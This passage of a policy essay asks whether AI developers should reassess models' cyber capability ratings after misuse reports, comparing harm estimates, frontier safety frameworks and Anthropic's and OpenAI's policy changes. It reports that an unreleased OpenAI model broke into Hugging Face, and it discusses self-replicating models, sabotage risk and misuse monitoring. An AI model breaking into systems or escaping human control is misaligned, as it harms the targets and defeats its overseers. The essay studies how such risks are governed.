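They start from an estimate that cybercrime without AI costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and divide this among ten types of attack. For ransomware against large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year, a 50% success rate and $4 million of harm per success, or $100 billion in total. They then suppose that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would lead to 5,000 more attempts, of which 60% would succeed, adding $12 billion. The 60% comes from Mythos Preview's six successes in ten attempts at the 32-step range.

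Across all ten types, the additional harm comes to $67.9 billion a year. But $49.9 billion of that would remain even if the model had failed the range test every time, because most of it comes from phishing and other simple crime. The total is therefore a poor measure of the advanced abilities that most cyber thresholds describe. The calculation also leaves out any benefit to defenders and counts only new attempts. If existing ransomware gangs also used the model and reached the same 60% success rate, the additional harm from ransomware against large companies would be $32 billion instead of $12 billion.

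Anterola and colleagues describe their values as their own illustrative assumptions. They point out that they have two estimates of the same success rate, 60% from the range and 8.4% from multiplying the stages of an attack, which differ by a factor of seven. They took the stage-by-stage figures from Barrett and colleagues' study of ransomware against smaller companies, which may not suit a takeover of a large network. They hope to replace such assumptions with data from breach records, insurance claims and the incident reports required by new laws in California and the EU.

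The misuse reports already allow a rough comparison. GTG-1002 broke into perhaps 4 of about 30 targets (13%), and the French-speaking activist broke into at least 14 of 42 (33%). Both rates fall between the two estimates. Anterola and colleagues attribute $18 billion of the $67.9 billion to attacks on large companies, which they assume will succeed 60% of the time. That $18 billion would fall to about $4 billion at a 13% success rate and about $10 billion at 33%. Neither rate should replace the 60%, because these attackers used different models for different purposes and Anthropic chose to publish the cases because they were notable. But the rates suggest that success on a range with no defenders overstates success against real companies.

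Jackson and colleagues propose a Bayesian network, which extends the calculation with *p* to many connected variables. Each variable, such as the model's skill or the quality of the victim's defences, has probabilities attached to its possible values, and links between variables show how one affects another. After an attack, an analyst enters the outcome and works backwards to see which causes have become more likely, a process they call diagnostic reasoning.

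Where data are scarce, an analyst can start the network from expert opinion, counted as a certain number of imaginary observations. Suppose experts estimated a 60% success rate and the analyst gave their opinion the weight of 20 observations. That would count as 12 successes in 20 attempts. Adding GTG-1002's 4 successes in 30 attempts would make 16 in 50 and lower the estimate to 32%. The weight of 20 is invented, and choosing a good weight is much of the difficulty. The analyst must also decide how far to trust the incident reports, since Jackson and colleagues warn that companies may overstate threats to drive demand for their products.

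Their only worked example is a small phishing network that predicts whether an employee will open a malicious message, based on factors such as how well the AI writes and how well email filters work. The research they draw on shows how much defences can matter. In one study, 54% of people clicked links in fully automated, personalized phishing emails, compared with 12% for ordinary ones, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognized 97.25% of phishing emails. If a filter that good had screened the personalized emails first, only about 1.5% of them would have led to a click.

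Jackson and colleagues suggest testing a larger network by giving it only the data from before an incident such as GTG-1002 and checking whether it predicts what happened. Their phishing network is too simple for this test because it doesn't cover what attackers do once they are inside a company.

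## Whether a misuse report should reopen a developer's determination

Even if an attack is only modest evidence of what a model can do, the developer might have a duty to the public to review its determination. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all say they learn from misuse. But they schedule new capability assessments mainly by how much their models have improved, and none of them has made an attack by outsiders an automatic reason to repeat an assessment.

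### What the frameworks say about evidence after release

A schedule that Anthropic adopted in October 2024 called for a new comprehensive assessment after either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months' worth of improvements to models it had already trained. Effective compute combines computing power with gains in efficiency, so tripling both produces a ninefold increase. Both triggers depend on what Anthropic has done to its models. GTG-1002 set off neither, because the attackers used a model that Anthropic had already released.

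In a March 2025 update to its safety policy, Anthropic committed to reconsider all its capability thresholds whenever it moved to a new set of required safeguards. It made such a move in May, when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. The policy still had no cyber threshold when Claude Opus 4.5 came out that November.

When OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it described "an ongoing commitment to reassess safeguards if new evidence emerges". A misuse report is surely new evidence, but the commitment concerns the safeguards for models that have reached High or Critical. If OpenAI has judged a model to be below High, the framework requires no such safeguards, so there are none to reassess.

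OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law, gives misuse a larger role. OpenAI says it may assess risks after a model's release, and that it draws on monitoring and investigations of serious incidents. It also records why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". Such conditions would be reasons to reopen a determination, but OpenAI does not say whether an attack would be one of them.

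The same document makes it easier for OpenAI to argue that an attack is consistent with a low rating. The lowest of its three cyber tiers includes models that give "material technical assistance to active cyber operations using known attack methodologies". One example listed for that tier, "coordinated campaigns affecting multiple organizations", could describe GTG-1002. The middle tier, whose main wording comes from the High threshold, includes models that can "automate and scale the volume of existing cyberattacks". If one of its own models were used in a similar campaign, OpenAI would have to decide whether the model had assisted the attackers or automated their work.

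Google assesses a new frontier model's capabilities before first releasing it outside the company. It assesses a later version if the model has improved enough to undermine the case for accepting its risks. After an incident, Google "may" update its safety case and its assessment of the risk that remains despite the safeguards, but it prepares these only for models that have reached one of its capability levels. For a model below those levels, Google says only that it reviews evidence from monitoring "as appropriate". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, is right that the company "still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability".

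Google requires stronger safeguards if people have often tried to misuse models at a given level, and may accept weaker ones if they rarely have. This is sensible, but it depends on good detection. A developer that missed most misuse would see a low rate and could conclude that it needed less protection.

All three companies thus find it easier to revise their safeguards after an attack than their view of the model. That makes sense when attackers have used prompts to bypass a model's refusals, because the safeguards failed. But it leaves a gap for models that a developer has judged below its threshold, the models people argue about after a misuse report.

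### What prompted the developers' decisions

Misuse has led developers to improve detection and has had some influence on their safeguards, but they have relied mostly on tests to decide whether a model's capabilities are dangerous.

| Date | Decision | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| After GTG-1002 | Anthropic improves its detection of cyber misuse | Misuse |
| February 2026 | Anthropic adds cyber safeguards for Claude Opus 4.6 | Tests and threat intelligence |
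| April 2026 | Anthropic restricts access to Claude Mythos Preview | The model's cyber abilities |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI says it cannot rule out Critical capability in Astra | Tests and expert assessments |
| August 2026 | OpenAI slows its training of new models | Tests of Astra and a break-in by another of its own models |

The February decision comes closest to using misuse as evidence of capability. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic cited GTG-1002 and the 2025 extortion case, and repeated its earlier warning that it might have to reconsider its assessments and safeguards. It concluded from both tests and threat intelligence that the model had "meaningfully improved cyber capabilities". It then added probes, detectors fast enough to catch misuse early, and said it might block malicious traffic in real time. It acknowledged that blocking could hinder legitimate security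 research.

By then, Anthropic wrote, the model had "saturated all of our current cyber evaluations", so the company could no longer use them to track progress. It used "saturated" loosely. The model solved essentially all of Cybench with 30 attempts at each puzzle, but scored only 66% on CyberGym with one attempt. It also solved 45 of the 49 challenges for which the card gives results by type. More worryingly, Anthropic's staff had seen signs of abilities they had expected to appear later. CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, spent a week on the model and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software.

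None of this could change a cyber determination, because Anthropic's policy still had no cyber threshold. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, was also confused on this point. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), published the same month, lists Anthropic's cyber wording in a table of members' thresholds.

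In the same card, Anthropic handled doubt about the model's AI research ability differently. Automated tests could no longer easily show that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher. None of the 16 employees Anthropic surveyed thought the model could do so, and Anthropic concluded that it had not crossed the threshold. But Anthropic also prepared a sabotage risk report to the standard its policy would have required above the threshold. Having a formal threshold therefore allowed Anthropic to act on its doubts before it had settled them. In cyber, it could choose new safeguards but had no fixed standard for deciding whether they were enough.

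Anthropic cannot have restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April because the public had misused it, since the public had never had access to the model. No cyber threshold required the restriction either. It does resemble a measure in version 2.2 of the policy, in which Anthropic promised to consider restricting access to models with advanced cyber skills, but that version was no longer in force.

Test scores had concerned OpenAI for months. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI began planning as though every new model could be High, and later rated GPT-5.3-Codex High for cybersecurity as a precaution, the first time it had given a model that rating. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra might be Critical, again citing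 its tests, along with the views of experts.

However, an incident can lead a developer to do much more than adjust its filters. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after the Astra finding and the break-in at Hugging Face by another of its unreleased models. No criminal was involved in that break-in, so it is weak evidence of how OpenAI would respond to a misuse report. But OpenAI's response shows that a company can treat an event outside its planned measurements as a reason to question its whole framework.

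### Why cyber disappeared from Anthropic's policy

Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. The new version has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems in a position to commit serious sabotage, and one for automated research. It has no cyber threshold and drops the old commitment to ongoing assessment of cyber operations.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the AI governance research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic did not explain the removal in the policy. They suggest that Anthropic may have come to think such risks unlikely to cause a catastrophe, which would fit the doubts it had expressed in the card for Claude Opus 4.5. That explanation fits somewhat less well with the decision to restrict Mythos Preview less than two months after the removal, though a company can restrict a model because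 it fears serious harm short of a catastrophe.

Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has no cyber threshold either. It requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Anthropic must also do a separate analysis if it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or if it finds that a model in internal use poses much greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Misuse of an existing model does not require a separate analysis.

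Anthropic could still discuss misuse in a Risk Report, because the policy sets only a minimum list of threat models and lets the company consider evidence other than tests. The policy also requires Anthropic to look back at decisions to use models inside the company between Risk Reports and say whether they still appear reasonable in light of "noteworthy new information". This is very close to what critics wanted after GTG-1002, but it would not apply to a model that Anthropic had released to customers.

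Anthropic also has obligations outside this policy. It uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe dangers, such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems. Laws can cover much smaller harms. OpenAI's framework for California's SB 53 and EU rules includes the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident. A cyberattack could plausibly do that much damage without threatening global stability. Anthropic deals with SB 53 in a separate compliance framework, so the missing threshold in its main policy does not mean it has no duties concerning cyber risk.

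### The case for looking again

The Frontier Model Forum's report supports part of the case for a duty to reassess. It recommends that developers use threat intelligence and incident reports to update their threat models, including the main assumptions behind them, and that they base threshold decisions on cumulative evidence from several sources. A developer that followed this advice would at least have to consider a serious attack the next time it made a determination. But the Forum does not call for developers to reopen a determination, and it admits that nobody yet knows how much evidence is enough to show that a model has crossed a threshold.

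A stronger reason is that mistakes can carry over from one model to the next. When a developer judges a new model by comparing it with one it has already assessed, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.1, a small improvement may seem safe only because the earlier assessment was wrong. Correcting the assessment of an old model can therefore be worthwhile even after most customers have stopped using the model.

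Anthropic has also found faults in its tests by reviewing them later. On its policy updates page, Anthropic (2026) reports that a 2024 internal review of how well it had followed its policy found that some tests lacked basic methods for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic thought it unlikely that this had led to a serious underestimate of the model's capabilities. An attack that seems to contradict a test result is at least as good a reason to check the test as a review of policy compliance.

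Some people are less worried about cyber misuse because a developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that small-scale misuse will probably occur, and the developer will notice it, before large-scale misuse occurs. This is a reasonable argument for being less strict before release, but only if the developer treats small attacks as warnings. If it bans the account without asking whether the model is more dangerous than it thought, the early warning is much less useful. The developer may also detect misuse late, as happened in the Mexican case.

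Misuse reports also become relatively more informative when a developer runs out of useful tests, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.6. But writing harder tests is usually better. GPT-5.6 Sol failed most of Irregular's newer challenges, so it was still possible to write tests that a strong model could not pass. Testers can also control the conditions, which nobody can do in a real attack.

### The costs of a duty to reassess

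A duty to review the determination after every case of misuse would be unworkable. In the year it studied, Anthropic banned an average of more than two accounts a day for cyber misuse. It has also found that frequent assessments can lower the quality of the work. When its policy required one every three months, its teams prioritized running tests on time over making them more thorough and improving their methods, so Anthropic lengthened the interval to six months. Frequent reviews after minor attacks could do similar harm.

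The results of a review can also be expensive. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's argument that its old policy gave it a perverse incentive not to declare that it had reached a higher threshold, because reaching one would have required very costly protections or even a pause. Anthropic had an interest in making this argument, which it used to justify loosening its commitments. But the admission is also against its interests, since it implies that outsiders were right to be wary of a company's determinations about itself.

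OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives some idea of the delay and computing power involved. The company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored.

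Those figures overstate the burden of a cyber finding alone, because OpenAI was also responding to the break-in at Hugging Face. They also concern the Critical level, and a High rating requires less. Still, a company facing such a burden would be tempted to explain away evidence that its model had crossed a threshold. OpenAI announced its finding anyway, which shows that companies do not always give in to that temptation.

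A duty to reassess might also discourage disclosure. If publishing a misuse report meant starting a costly review, a developer might keep more cases to itself or describe them less vividly. There is no direct evidence that this would happen, but Anthropic has described the same incentive for thresholds, and here it would apply earlier, when a developer decides what to disclose. When Anthropic called GTG-1002 a "fundamental shift", it had no cyber threshold, so the admission had no consequences under its own policy. It might have chosen milder words if that description could have triggered ASL-3.

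The best answer to this objection is to base the duty to reassess on what a developer knows, whether or not it publishes. A company that has to review its determination as soon as its investigators discover a serious attack gains little by keeping the attack quiet. But someone outside the company would have to be able to check that it complied. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model above the automated-research threshold and omits important information, or if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one. A separate outside review, roughly once a year, checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right. Williams and Freund's complaint that Anthropic is "grading its own homework" would apply to reassessments too.

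Developers could also share the details privately. The Frontier Model Forum considers information about misuse valuable for improving safeguards, but warns that sharing it requires companies to build trust with one another and deal with legal limits, privacy and commercial secrets. Anthropic still shared technical indicators from GTG-1002 with other AI developers. Describing the attackers' scaffold to outside testers would be a modest further step, and would let them check the company's conclusions without publishing instructions that other attackers could follow.

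### A review that does not presume the answer

The burden is much easier to justify if a misuse report requires a developer to investigate but leaves the outcome open. Anthropic took a similar approach in October 2024 to models that could copy themselves and survive without human help, replacing a threshold with what it called a checkpoint. If a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would test it further and speed up its own preparations, but the model would not automatically need stronger safeguards. A serious misuse report could have the same effect.

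The duty would also need a limit. A sensible one is to reopen a determination only when an attack conflicts with a reason the developer gave for that determination. GTG-1002 would have qualified, because it bore directly on Anthropic's belief that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could not run an operation mostly by itself. An attack like Amazon's firewall case, in which AI mainly helped with planning and programming, would not. OpenAI says it already records the conditions under which its reasons might no longer hold. If developers published such conditions with each determination, outsiders could tell whether a new attack met one.

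The review could start with a few weeks of testing. After GTG-1002, Anthropic could have given its models a scaffold like the attackers' and repeated the cyber ranges that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed. If the model had still failed, Anthropic would have had a much better answer to its critics. If it had succeeded, Anthropic would have known to correct the statement in its system card. These tests would have cost far less than pausing a training run and produced better evidence than either the original tests or the attack.

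It would now be harder to hold Anthropic to such a review than OpenAI or Google, which each have a written cyber threshold to compare the results with. Under version 3.4, Anthropic could repeat every test and still have to decide afterwards what result would have been worrying.
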